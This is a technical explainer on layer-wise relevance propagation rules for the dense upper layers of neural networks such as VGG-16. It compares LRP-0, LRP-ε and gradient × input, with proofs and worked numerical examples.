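# Layer-wise relevance propagation rules for the fully connected upper layers of neural networks

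## Relevance propagation and the dense layers at the top of a network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains individual outputs of a neural network. It takes the score that an image classifier gives one class, such as "rooster", and divides it among the pixels of the image. Positive shares count as evidence for the class and negative shares as evidence against it, and the shares form a heat map that can be laid over the image. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, by Bach, Binder and colleagues, introduced the method in 2015. LRP works backwards through the network one layer at a time, and the user needs a rule for dividing the score at each layer. In image classifiers, the layers nearest the output often get a different rule from the layers further down. The upper layers are often dense, while the lower ones are convolutional.

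### Neurons, layers and logits

A neuron computes one number, its activation, from the activations of the neurons in the layer below. Write a_j for the activation of a lower neuron j, and w_jk for the weight on the connection from j to a higher neuron k. The product z_jk = a_j w_jk is the contribution of j to k. Adding up all the contributions to k, plus a constant b_k called the bias, gives the pre-activation:

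z_k = Σ_j z_jk + b_k

The activation is then a_k = max(0, z_k). This function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Most work on LRP concerns ReLU networks. Their hidden activations are never negative, so above the first layer a contribution has the same sign as its weight.

In a dense, or fully connected, layer, every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer below. A neuron in a convolutional layer receives input only from a small patch of the layer below, and the layer uses the same weights at every position, so it works like a set of small pattern detectors slid across the image.

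VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, keeps its convolutional and dense layers in separate blocks. A 224 × 224 pixel image first passes through thirteen convolutional layers, with pooling steps that shrink the grid. The result is a 7 × 7 grid with 512 values at each position, or 25,088 values in total. Three dense layers follow, with 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 neurons. They hold about 124 million of the network's 138 million parameters, most of them in the connections from the 25,088 values to the first dense layer. Practitioners rarely deploy VGG-16 any more, according to *Blocks, Bottlenecks, and Branches*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, but much of the advice about LRP rules was developed around networks with this structure.

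The last 1,000 neurons have no ReLU. Each produces a raw score, called a logit, for one of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet competition, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

### The backward pass

LRP starts from an ordinary forward pass in which the computer stores every activation. The user then picks a class, usually the one the network predicted. The output neuron for that class gets its own logit as its relevance, R, and the other 999 get zero. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues suggest starting instead from the true class when the network has made a mistake, or from any other class whose evidence one wants to inspect.

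Most users read the probability, but the logit is the better quantity to explain because contributions to a probability near 1 can be misleading. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) gives a small example that adds two inputs and passes the sum through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the first input is 100 and the other is 0, the output rises from 0.5 to nearly 1, and the first input contributes 0.5. If both are 100, the output is almost the same, but each input contributes 0.25, so the first input's contribution has halved although its value hasn't changed. Measured on the sum before the sigmoid, its contribution is 100 in both cases. The paper uses the example to discuss its own method, but the same problem affects any explanation of a confident probability.

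The same paper also points out a drawback of starting from the logit. A feature that raises all 1,000 logits by the same amount does not change the probabilities, yet it receives relevance in an explanation of any single logit. The proposed remedy is to take each weight into the output layer and subtract the average weight from the same neuron to all the classes.

Now take any neuron k whose relevance R_k is already known. LRP splits R_k into shares R_j←k, one for each neuron j that feeds into k. The relevance of j is the sum of the shares that reach it from above:

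R_j = Σ_k R_j←k

Most rules compute the shares as a fraction of R_k:

R_j = Σ_k ( q_jk / Σ_i q_ik ) R_k

Here q_jk is a measure of how much j mattered to k, and the sum over i in the denominator covers every input to k. The obvious measure is the contribution itself, q_jk = z_jk, which makes the denominator the pre-activation z_k and the fraction z_jk / z_k. Other rules alter the contributions first or add something to the denominator.

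In VGG-16, only one output neuron has any relevance at the start, and the first step down divides its logit among the 4,096 neurons below. At the next step, each of those neurons can pass a share to each of the 4,096 neurons in the layer beneath, which makes nearly 17 million shares. The step after that involves about 103 million. Many of these shares are zero, because a neuron with zero activation contributes and receives nothing. In the convolutional layers below, each neuron can pass relevance only to a nearby patch.

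The fan-out of relevance in dense layers seems to be a real difficulty. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) advise keeping the number of dense layers low because, in their experience, LRP spreads relevance over too many neurons there and the explanation becomes less selective. They give no measurement of this effect. Their default rule at the time used only positive contributions, so it is unclear how much of the problem comes from dense layers themselves and how much from that rule.

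In the VGG-16 example, the chosen class enters the calculation only at the first step. If someone explains "hen" instead of "rooster" for the same photograph, the starting logit and the 4,096 weights leading into it change, but every activation and all the weights further down stay the same. Any difference between the two heat maps therefore has to come from that first step and persist through two more dense layers before reaching the convolutional part of the network.

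### Conservation, and what it leaves open

The shares of a neuron's relevance are supposed to add up to the relevance that it had: Σ_j R_j←k = R_k. If this holds at every neuron it holds for whole layers, and then for the whole network:

Σ_i R_i = … = Σ_j R_j = Σ_k R_k = logit

Under the conservation property, the relevance a neuron receives from the layer above equals the relevance it passes to the layer below. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, compare this to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits. Conservation means the values in a heat map are in the same units as the logit, so a pixel with relevance 0.3 accounts for 0.3 of the logit.

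Biases complicate this. LRP usually treats the bias as an extra input, neuron 0, with activation a_0 = 1 and weight w_0k = b_k. Suppose neuron k receives contributions of 6 and −2 and has a bias of 1, so that z_k = 5, and suppose its relevance R_k is also 5. Sharing the relevance by z_jk / z_k gives the two inputs 6 and −2, and the bias 1. There is no layer beneath the bias, so its share stops there and only 4 reaches the layer below. In general, the bias receives the fraction b_k / z_k of the relevance, and if the bias is negative and z_k is positive, the real inputs together receive more than R_k. The pixel relevances in a real heat map therefore rarely add up exactly to the logit. Bach and colleagues mention that the bias's share can be redistributed to the ordinary inputs if the exact total matters. Some rules, including the stabilised rule (LRP-ε), also lose relevance by design.

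Even exact conservation does not determine how a neuron's relevance is divided among its inputs. Suppose a neuron has no bias, a relevance of 4, and two inputs that contribute 6 and −2. Dividing the relevance in proportion to the contributions gives 6 and −2, while dividing it in proportion to their absolute values gives 3 and 1. Both pairs add up to 4, but the second input counts against the output under the first rule and for it under the second. Bach and colleagues use a counterexample of this kind, and object that the absolute-value rule treats every input as supporting the prediction, which is unrealistic for many classification problems.

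LRP is defined by a set of constraints, and any procedure that meets them counts as LRP. A user can add further constraints, for example that a larger contribution should never receive a smaller share of the relevance, but many rules will still satisfy them all. The user can also choose a different rule for each layer. Propagating relevance down through a layer requires only the activations that enter the layer, the layer's weights, and the relevance that has arrived from above, regardless of which rule produced that relevance.

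### Gradient × input

The gradient offers an explanation with no rule to choose. It is the derivative of the output with respect to each input: how fast the logit would change if one nudged that pixel. Multiplying each derivative by the value of its input gives gradient × input,

x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

where f is the logit and x_i is the input. The two quantities answer different questions, as Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show with a toy model of two investments. The capital after ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The gradient is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second, so anyone with a spare dollar should put it in the second. But suppose the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. Of the final $115,000, the first investment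 then accounts for $105,000 and the second for $10,000, and these are the values of gradient × input. The ranking has reversed.

Like gradient × input, LRP is meant to divide the output that the network actually gave among its inputs. On this view, Montavon and colleagues write, an input is relevant if it is "both present in the data, and if the model reacts ...". In a deep network, the derivative changes from point to point, so gradient × input gives only what Shrikumar and colleagues describe as a first-order estimate of how far the output would fall if the input were set to zero. Gradient × input matters for the dense layers because the simplest LRP rule is closely related to it.

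### Faithfulness

With so many admissible rules, one needs a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the network used to produce its output. This can't be judged from the heat map alone, because a map that highlights the rooster in an image can look right when the network used something else, as it may well have. Ancona and colleagues warn that people who judge by eye will favour methods whose maps match their expectations over methods that follow the network more closely.

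In experiments on handwritten digits by Bach and colleagues, the heat maps for a "3" put strong positive relevance on parts of the blank background on the left, where an "8" would have had strokes. When they inverted the highest-scoring background pixels in about a thousand test images of a "3", the score for "3" fell quickly and the network began to classify the images as "8". The blank space had therefore affected the network's output, as the heat maps indicated. A test that compared the heat maps with an outline of the digit would have counted this relevance as an error, and a viewer might have done the same.

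This procedure, now known as pixel-flipping, has become a common test of faithfulness. It removes or alters pixels in order of relevance, highest first, and records the logit or probability after each step. The faster this value falls, the better the explanation has identified what the output depended on. The result also depends partly on how the pixels are removed. A grey patch, for example, hides a flower better than it hides a grey road. A steep fall can also mislead. Samek and colleagues tested integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the real one, and it produced by far the steepest early drop. Yet in their example, a photograph of a dog lost most of its score after 10% of the flipping while still looking almost intact. The method had found the pixels to which the network was most sensitive but missed much of the pattern that made the image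 a dog. Pixel-flipping is still better evidence than a visually pleasing heatmap, though a small difference between two curves probably does not deserve much weight.

### One network, several rules

A composite applies different rules to different layers of one network. In Samek and colleagues' rooster example, the two dense layers at the top use LRP-ε, and the convolutional layers below use the z+ rule, which shares relevance over positive contributions only. The resulting heat map puts most of the relevance on the bird's head and comb. Their table of rules likewise lists the unstabilised rule (LRP-0) and LRP-ε for dense layers, and LRP-αβ and LRP-γ, which can both favour positive contributions, for convolutional layers. Earlier, in 2017, Montavon and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the later chapter, had recommended the z+ rule as the default for all hidden layers, including dense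 ones.

We still need to ask which rule the dense layers should use and whether the change of advice was justified. We also need to ask what the stabiliser in LRP-ε does to an explanation besides preventing division by a number close to zero. The hardest question to settle is whether the choice of rule should depend on entanglement, as some argue. Entanglement is the state in which one neuron carries parts of several concepts and one concept extends over several neurons.

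## The unstabilised rule and its equivalence to gradient × input

LRP-0, the plainest of the LRP rules, shares relevance in proportion to the contributions, with the pre-activation z_k, bias included, as the denominator:

R_j = Σ_k ( a_j w_jk / z_k ) R_k

Bach and colleagues presented LRP as something different from taking partial derivatives, since its formulas do not require a differentiable activation function. For LRP-0 in a ReLU network, however, the difference disappears. If the backward pass starts from a single logit f and uses LRP-0 all the way down, then every neuron j in every layer receives

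R_j = a_j · ∂f/∂a_j

At the pixels, this is exactly gradient × input.

### The proof

The proof is by induction, starting at the output layer and moving down. The chosen logit starts with relevance f, which equals f times the derivative of f with respect to itself, 1. The other logits have relevance zero, and the derivative of f with respect to them is also zero. So the formula holds in the output layer.

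Now suppose it holds for all neurons k in some layer, so that R_k = a_k · ∂f/∂a_k. If neuron k is active, the ReLU has left its pre-activation unchanged and a_k = z_k. The share it passes to neuron j is then

( a_j w_jk / z_k ) · z_k · ∂f/∂a_k = a_j · w_jk · ∂f/∂a_k

and the denominator has cancelled. If neuron k is inactive, a_k is zero, so R_k is zero and j gets nothing from it. The derivative ∂a_k/∂a_j follows the same pattern, because it equals w_jk when k is active and zero when k is inactive. Either way, the share is a_j · ∂a_k/∂a_j · ∂f/∂a_k. Adding up the shares over all k gives, by the chain rule, a_j · ∂f/∂a_j. The formula therefore holds one layer further down, and so on to the pixels. (The output layer has no ReLU, so a_k = z_k there whatever the sign.)

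By the same argument, each bias receives a relevance of b_k · ∂f/∂z_k, and these bias relevances add up to the logit minus the sum of the pixel relevances.

Shrikumar and colleagues published the first proof in 2016. They followed the rule through two successive layers and showed that the activation of the middle neuron appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it cancels. They required piecewise linear activations, biases included in the denominator, and an output neuron whose relevance equals its own activation. The first condition is slightly too broad, because the cancellation requires the ratio a_k / z_k to equal the slope of the activation function. This is true of ReLU but not, for example, of a ReLU capped at 6, where a pre-activation of 10 gives a ratio of 0.6 and a slope of zero.

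Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) give the induction in an appendix to *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks*. They assume only ReLU and max-pooling, and treat biases as constant input neurons. The equivalence still holds with max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in a patch, because both the gradient and the relevance go entirely to the neuron that supplied that value. Ancona and colleagues later derived the result as a special case of a formula for any activation function, assuming the stabiliser ε is small enough to ignore.

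Later summaries state the conditions slightly differently. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the equivalence for ReLU networks without biases, but the proof requires only that the biases stay in the denominator. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes the two methods as equivalent "within a scaling factor". Such a factor appears when propagation starts from 1 instead of from the logit f, which divides the whole heat map by f.

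One gradient computation and one multiplication give the same numbers as LRP-0, so its divisions are unnecessary in practice. This also holds when only the upper layers use LRP-0. If the three dense layers of VGG-16 use it, the relevance that reaches each of the 25,088 values below them is that value times the derivative of the logit with respect to it, whatever rule the convolutional layers use.

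### A small network worked through

Take a network with three inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons, two logits and no biases. The inputs are x = (2, 1, 1). Neuron h1 has weights (1, −1, 0) and neuron h2 has weights (1, 1, −2.9), so

h1 = 2 − 1 + 0 = 1
h2 = 2 + 1 − 2.9 = 0.1

The logits are A = 2·h1 + 10·h2 = 3 and B = h1 − 5·h2 = 0.5.

To explain A, LRP-0 first divides the logit of 3 into 2 for h1 and 1 for h2. It then divides h1's 2 in the proportions 2 : −1 : 0, with a denominator of 1. It divides h2's 1 in the proportions 2 : 1 : −2.9, but the denominator is only 0.1, so the shares are 20, 10 and −29. For B, the hidden neurons receive 1 and −0.5, and the same two steps give the last column.

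| Input | From h1, for A | From h2, for A | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 2 | 4 | 20 | 24 | −8 |
| x2 = 1 | −2 | 10 | 8 | −6 |
| x3 = 1 | 0 | −29 | −29 | 14.5 |

The totals are 3 and 0.5, as conservation requires. Gradient × input gives the same values as LRP-0 for both A and B. The gradient of A is 2·(1, −1, 0) + 10·(1, 1, −2.9) = (12, 8, −29), and multiplying by the inputs gives (24, 8, −29). The gradient of B is (1, −1, 0) − 5·(1, 1, −2.9) = (−4, −6, 14.5), which gives (−8, −6, 14.5).

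For two of the three inputs, the relevance does not predict how the logit A changes when the input is set to zero. The second input has a relevance of 8 for A, which looks like strong support, but setting it to zero raises A from 3 to 4, because h2 switches off and h1 doubles. Setting the first input to zero lowers A by 3, not by 24. Only the third input's relevance predicts the effect correctly, since removing that input raises A by 29. Removing x1 or x2 switches off at least one ReLU, so the first-order estimate fails.

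### When a small denominator matters

The usual objection to LRP-0 is that it divides by numbers close to zero. Bach and colleagues warned that the relevances can become unbounded when a pre-activation is small. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, still call division by small values the main drawback of current methods.

The warning is correct for one neuron with a fixed relevance. But when LRP-0 runs all the way from one logit, a neuron's relevance shrinks along with its pre-activation, and the ratio R_k / z_k stays equal to the gradient ∂f/∂a_k. Raising x3 from 1 to 1.03 in the example reduces the pre-activation of h2 from 0.1 to 0.013 and its relevance for A from 1 to 0.13, so the ratio is still 10. The three inputs have relevances of 24, 8 and −29.87, almost the same as before. A program needs to guard only against dividing zero by zero.

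So the large numbers in the table come from the weight of 10 above h2 and from contributions to h2 that nearly cancel, not from the small denominator as such. The network computes a small number as the difference of large ones, and the LRP-0 scores show each of the large ones in full.

The relevances also jump when x3 rises slightly further, to 1.04, and h2 switches off. They change from (24, 8, −29.87) to (4, −2, 0), although logit A moves only from 2.13 to 2. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, for the image classifier ResNet101, that the gradient of a ReLU network is constant within each linear region (a set of inputs over which no ReLU switches) but discontinuous between regions. LRP-0 inherits these discontinuities. The stabilised rule damps neurons like h2, which is more useful than preventing a division error.

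Division can still produce very large relevances when a condition of the proof fails, for example when a different rule is used above LRP-0. Most common rules do no harm there. LRP-ε, LRP-γ and the z+ rule all give neuron k a relevance that contains its activation as a factor, so a small activation still cancels at the next step, even though the ratio is no longer the true gradient. Rules that ignore the size of the activation can cause the problem. Kindermans and colleagues suggest one that shares relevance among all active inputs in proportion to their squared weights. If this rule were applied to the output layer of the example, with LRP-0 below and h2 at 0.001, logit A would be 2.01 and h2 would receive 100/104 of it, about 1.93. Dividing by 0.001 would then send about 3,865 units of relevance to the first input.

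Leaving the bias out of the denominator has a similar effect. If h2 has a bias of 0.099 and its contributions add up to 0.001, its activation is 0.1 as before and its relevance for A is 1, but the shares are now 2,000, 1,000 and −2,999. Nyiri and Gibaru's version of LRP-0 omits the bias, whereas Bach and colleagues include it in z_k. Nyiri and Gibaru trained a network of three dense layers on handwritten digits with uneven grey backgrounds. They found that LRP-0 picked out unconvincing pixels and blamed small denominators, which could be right for their formula.

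Small denominators aren't the only possible cause of noisy LRP-0 maps, though. Kindermans and colleagues added increasing noise to handwritten digits and used LRP-0 to explain a network with one hidden layer of 200 neurons. Without noise the maps were crisp, partly because the background pixels were exactly zero, so multiplying the gradient by the input gave them zero relevance. As the noise increased, the maps deteriorated. A grey background would expose the gradient in the same way, even without small denominators.

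The equivalence also depends on the activation function. In the general formula of Ancona and colleagues, LRP with a negligible ε equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio of output to input, a_k / z_k, replaces the slope at each neuron. For ReLU the ratio equals the slope, and for tanh it never exceeds 1. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is zero, so at z_k = 0.001 the ratio is about 500, while the slope is 0.25. Softplus, a smoothed ReLU, also produces very large ratios near zero. When Ancona and colleagues tested sigmoid and softplus networks on handwritten digits, the relevance was concentrated on a few pixels, and they suspect that this ratio was the cause.

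Finally, the user may start from several logits at once. If class c starts with relevance r_c instead of its score f_c, the result is

R_j = a_j · Σ_c ( r_c / f_c ) · ∂f_c/∂a_j

The factor r_c / f_c only rescales the whole map when there is one class, but with several classes it changes how their maps are weighted against each other. To explain why A beats B in the example, one can start with 3 for A and −0.5 for B. This gives (32, 14, −43.5), which correctly divides the margin of 2.5 among the inputs. The seemingly reasonable choice of 1 and −1 instead divides A's map by 3 and B's by 0.5, which gives B's map six times the weight of A's. If B's logit were 0.001, its map would be multiplied by 1,000 and would dominate the result.

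### Gradient shattering

Since LRP-0 reproduces the gradient, it also has the gradient's faults. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) describes the explanations as typically noisy, and Samek and colleagues attribute the noise to shattered gradients, a problem that gets worse with depth.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied how the gradient varies with the input in networks that take a single number as input and have 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. They left the weights at their random starting values and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers it resembled white noise, with almost no correlation between the gradients at neighbouring inputs.

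The gradients for two inputs become less correlated as the number of layers between a neuron and the output grows. Each gradient is a sum over paths through the network, and a path contributes only if every neuron on it is active. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half the neurons in a layer, and that a quarter of the neurons are active for both. A neuron that is active for one input is then active for the other with probability one half. If every neuron on a path through L layers is active for one input, they are all active for the other with probability 1/2^L, and the correlation between the two gradients falls at the same rate.

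In VGG-16, two hidden dense layers lie between the 25,088 convolutional outputs and the logits, so the correlation would be 1/4 for those outputs. For the pixels, which are fifteen hidden layers from the logits, it would be 1/32,768. This is the best argument for allowing LRP-0 in a few dense layers at the top but not throughout the network.

The figures themselves are unreliable. The theorem applies to fully connected networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering. Two photographs of roosters presumably also share far more than a quarter of their active neurons in the upper layers. The correlation also decays much more slowly in residual networks, whose skip connections carry activations past some of the layers. With suitable normalisation, it falls roughly as 1/√L.

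Trained networks do have rough gradients, however. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers that differed only in how smooth their version of ReLU was. The closer the activation was to a true ReLU, the grainier the gradients became. They conclude that the grain reflects sharp transitions in the function the network has learned, and that methods which smooth it away explain a somewhat different function. On this account, a noisy LRP-0 map accurately describes the function very close to the input, but that neighbourhood is too small for the map to be of much use for explaining why the network classified the image as a rooster.

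LRP-0 suffers from gradient shattering even though it works layer by layer, which makes it an exception to the claim by Samek and colleagues that propagation methods avoid the problem. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, extend the point to the theory behind many LRP rules, which approximates each layer around a chosen reference point. If the reference points do not change with small changes in the input, the layer-by-layer calculation reduces to the gradient times the distance from the reference. They also note that the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth, which leaves each region tiny. Any protection against shattering must come from how a rule differs from LRP-0.

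Samek and colleagues accept LRP-0 only where the function is simple, such as at the very top of a convolutional network. Kindermans and colleagues also consider it reliable for higher layers because they have less noise, but they take this claim from earlier work, and their own experiment explains only input pixels. LRP-0 can still be unstable in a short stack of dense layers. In the example network, which has a single hidden layer, changing one input by 0.01 cut the relevance of another from 24 to 4.

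## The stabilised rule and what the size of ε changes

LRP-ε adds a constant to the denominator of LRP-0:

R_j = Σ_k ( a_j w_jk / (z_k + ε · sign(z_k)) ) R_k

The user chooses ε, a positive number. Multiplying it by the sign of z_k ensures that it moves the denominator away from zero. The sign function normally returns zero for a pre-activation of exactly zero, so that case needs a convention. The Python library tdhook, for example, treats zero as positive.

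Matching the sign of ε to that of the pre-activation hardly matters in the hidden layers of a ReLU network, since a neuron with a negative pre-activation has an activation of zero and no relevance to pass on. It does matter in the output layer, which has no ReLU. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) explains a network that forecasts the three variables of the Lorenz-63 system, a simple chaotic model of convection. Two of these variables are often negative. The paper's formula adds a positive ε of 0.1 whatever the sign of the output. Taken literally, it would multiply the whole map by 11 for an output of −0.11 and reverse every sign in the map for an output of −0.05.

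### A soft gate at each neuron

The proof that LRP-0 equals gradient × input needs only a small change to cover LRP-ε. Write c_k for the ratio R_k / a_k of an active neuron. Under LRP-0 this ratio is the gradient ∂f/∂a_k. Under LRP-ε, an active hidden neuron still has a_k = z_k, so the share it passes to neuron j is

( a_j w_jk / (z_k + ε) ) · z_k c_k = a_j · w_jk · g_k · c_k, where g_k = z_k / (z_k + ε)

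Adding up the shares over all k and dividing by a_j gives

c_j = Σ_k w_jk g_k c_k

Ordinary backpropagation computes the gradient with the same formula, except that g_k is 1 for every active neuron and 0 for every inactive one. LRP-ε therefore assigns each input a relevance equal to its value times a modified gradient, in which each active neuron passes back the fraction z_k / (z_k + ε) of the signal instead of all of it. A neuron with a pre-activation of 10ε passes back 91%, one at ε half, and one at ε/10 only 9%.

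A soft gate also removes the jumps that LRP-0 inherits from the gradient. When a neuron switches on, its gate opens gradually from zero, so the relevances change continuously with the input. However, the gate opens over a range of pre-activations comparable to ε, so if ε is a millionth, the change still looks like a jump in practice. Max-pooling can also cause jumps when a different neuron in the patch becomes the largest.

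A neuron without a bias passes on g_k R_k, its relevance multiplied by its gate, and loses the remaining fraction ε / (z_k + ε). These losses compound with depth because an input's relevance is a sum over paths through the network, and each neuron on a path multiplies that path's term by its gate. If every gate in VGG-16 were 0.9, 81% of the relevance would remain after the two hidden dense layers and 21% after all fifteen hidden layers.

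Samek and colleagues describe ε as absorbing relevance where the contributions to a neuron are weak or contradictory, but the fraction absorbed depends only on the sum of the contributions. It is the same for contributions of 0.06 and 0.04 as for 10 and −9.9. If large contributions nearly cancel but leave a sum well above ε, little relevance is absorbed and the shares can still be very large. With contributions of 1,001 and −1,000, a relevance of 1 and ε = 0.1, a neuron sends down shares of 910 and −909. Koenen and Wright (2023) note in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* that relevances in deep networks can grow from layer to layer under LRP-ε as well as LRP-0, because positive and negative contributions cancel in the denominator but not in the shares.

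### The example network with ε

In the example network from the discussion of LRP-0, the hidden neurons h1 and h2 have activations of 1 and 0.1, and their relevances for logit A are 2 and 1. If the output layer keeps LRP-0 and the lower layer uses LRP-ε with ε = 0.1, the gates of h1 and h2 are 0.91 and 0.5. With ε = 1, they are 0.5 and 0.09.

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance for A, ε = 0 | 24 | 8 | −29 | 3 |
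| Relevance for A, ε = 0.1 | 13.6 | 3.2 | −14.5 | 2.32 |
| Relevance for A, ε = 1 | 3.8 | −0.09 | −2.6 | 1.09 |
| Fall in A when the input is set to zero | 3 | −1 | −29 | |

The second input's relevance changes sign at ε = 0.8. This input contributes negatively to h1 and positively to h2, and as ε grows, h2 loses relevance faster than h1 until the negative share outweighs the positive one. An ε of this size can therefore turn evidence for a class into evidence against it, as well as preventing division by zero.

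In this case the new sign agrees with the effect of removing the input, which raises A. The first input's relevance also moves close to the effect of removing it, but the third input's relevance, which was correct under LRP-0, becomes far too small. So a larger ε can make some relevances more accurate and others less accurate. It favours paths through strongly activated neurons, whether or not those paths matter most when an input changes.

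As ε grows further, the sum of the three relevances tends to zero, but their ratio approaches 6 : −1 : −2.9 because each gate becomes nearly proportional to its neuron's activation. A heat map with colours scaled to the largest value would show this pattern at full strength, without showing how much relevance had been lost.

Removing relevance can also raise the total when some of it is negative. For logit B, the hidden relevances are 1 and −0.5, and ε = 0.1 raises their sum from 0.5 to 0.66 because it halves the negative relevance of h2 but removes only 9% of the positive relevance of h1. Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, can report the difference between the output and the sum of the relevances as the convergence delta. At ε = 0.1, the delta would be 0.68 for A and −0.16 for B. Losses of opposite sign can cancel, so a delta near zero is weak evidence that ε has had little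 effect. In networks with biases, the delta also includes the biases' shares.

In the example, the stabilised rule also makes the relevance of x1 change gradually as h2 switches off. With ε = 0.1, it falls from 13.6 at x3 = 1 to 5.9 at 1.03 and 3.6 at 1.04, where h2 is off. Under LRP-0, it jumps from 24 to 4. The stabilised explanation still changes a great deal over a small range of x3.

A less obvious drawback of a fixed ε is that its effect depends on the scale of the pre-activations, which is arbitrary. If the three weights into h2 are multiplied by 10 and the weights out of it are divided by 10, the network computes the same logits for every input, and LRP-0 gives the same relevances. But the activation of h2 is now 1, so its gate at ε = 0.1 rises from 0.5 to 0.91, and the relevances for A become (21.8, 7.3, −26.4) instead of (13.6, 3.2, −14.5). The same ε can therefore give quite different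 explanations for two networks that compute the same function. Setting ε in proportion to the typical pre-activation in a layer removes the dependence on the scale of the layer as a whole, but not on the scale of a single neuron such as h2.

### No change of pattern at the last layer

In the output layer, ε has almost no effect on the explanation of a single logit f. The only neuron with relevance there is the chosen class, so all the shares have the same denominator. Every neuron below receives its LRP-0 relevance multiplied by

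|f| / ( |f| + ε )

All the later steps are linear in the relevance that arrives from above, so the same factor scales every pixel's relevance. The map becomes slightly fainter but keeps its pattern. Montavon (2016), in *Tutorial*, uses a photograph to which VGG-16 gives a logit of 11.0 for "castle". Even ε = 1 in the output layer would reduce the relevance values in that map by only 8%.

As long as the user explains one class at a time, the choice between LRP-0 and LRP-ε can therefore change the relevance pattern only in layers below the top dense layer. In VGG-16, this leaves two dense layers where the choice matters.

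With several classes, the factor differs between classes and reduces the maps of those with small logits the most. In the explanation of why A beats B, an ε of 1 in the output layer multiplies A's map by 0.75 and B's by 0.33, so B's weight relative to A's in the combined map is less than half what it is under LRP-0.

### The deep Taylor interpretation

Samek and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for LRP-ε, based on a framework called deep Taylor decomposition. It treats a neuron's relevance as a function of the activations in the layer below,

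R_k = c_k · max(0, Σ_j a_j w_jk + b_k)

with c_k held constant, and expands this function around a reference point ã. On the active side of the ReLU the function is linear, so the first-order terms give neuron j the share

(a_j − ã_j) · w_jk · c_k

If the reference point is the origin, the share is a_j w_jk c_k, which is LRP-0. If the reference point is δ times the actual activations, with δ = ε / (z_k + ε), every share is multiplied by 1 − δ. This factor is the gate g_k, so the result is LRP-ε. For h2 at ε = 0.1, δ is one half and the reference point is (1, 0.5, 0.5), halfway between the origin and the input. At ε = 1, the reference point is about (1.8, 0.9, 0.9).

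On this reading, LRP-0 is noisy because its reference point, the origin, is far from the data and brings irrelevant factors into the explanation, while the reference point of LRP-ε is closer and gives a better context. Distance may account for part of the difference between the two rules, but it can't account for all of it.

Moving the reference point along the line to the origin multiplies all of a neuron's shares by the same factor, so their proportions do not change. The shares from h2, for example, remain in the proportions 2 : 1 : −2.9. The map changes only because δ is larger for weakly activated neurons than for strongly activated ones, which is the same soft gate effect.

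Sixt and Landgraf reject the theory itself. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is reliable only if the reference point lies in the same linear region as the input, and the origin often doesn't. For instance, a neuron with a bias of −1 is inactive at the origin and has zero gradient there. They prove that working layer by layer does not relax this condition, because the recursion allows only reference points within the linear region of the network above that layer. They also computed the reference points for LRP-0, LRP-γ, the z+ rule and one further rule in a small, untrained three-layer network, and for every rule some of the points fell outside the region.

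The paper did not test LRP-ε, but for a single neuron one can calculate the pre-activation at the rule's reference point, which is z_k (ε + b_k) / (z_k + ε). This is positive whenever the bias is zero or positive. If the bias is negative, it is positive only when ε is larger than the size of the bias. An ε of a millionth will rarely be large enough, so the theory fits larger values of ε better.

Their other objection applies to LRP-ε more directly. Fixed reference points give a form of gradient × input, which LRP-ε avoids because its reference points move with the activations. But the relevance in the next layer down then also depends on how the reference points move. The theory hardly restricts this movement, so a suitable choice of reference points can produce any explanation. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that "a theory under which anything can be justified is clearly insufficient".

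Samek and colleagues do not discuss these objections, though their derivation partly answers them. Because they hold c_k constant, the movement of the reference points in higher layers does not enter the calculation. They defend this by arguing that c_k depends on the activations only through two nested sums, which weaken the influence of each activation. Sixt and Landgraf counter that c_k can be constant at most locally, as long as the reference point stays within the linear region.

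The example network supports the doubt. With ε = 0.1, the ratio of relevance to input for x1 falls from 6.8 to 3.0 when x3 rises by 3%, and the theory would treat that ratio as constant if there were another layer beneath. The example has only two hidden neurons, which dilute very little, and a layer of 4,096 may dilute more. Still, the Taylor argument does not single out LRP-ε, so the case for the rule has to rest on what the gate does and on how the resulting maps perform in tests.

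### Values of ε in practice

Most LRP software sets ε to a tiny constant. In Zennit, a PyTorch library for LRP, ε defaults to 10⁻⁶ and takes the sign of each pre-activation. Setting it to zero gives LRP-0. The same default is used in tdhook, which adapts some of Zennit's code, and in the Julia package documented in Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*. The R package innsight uses 0.01, according to its help page, *Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)*.

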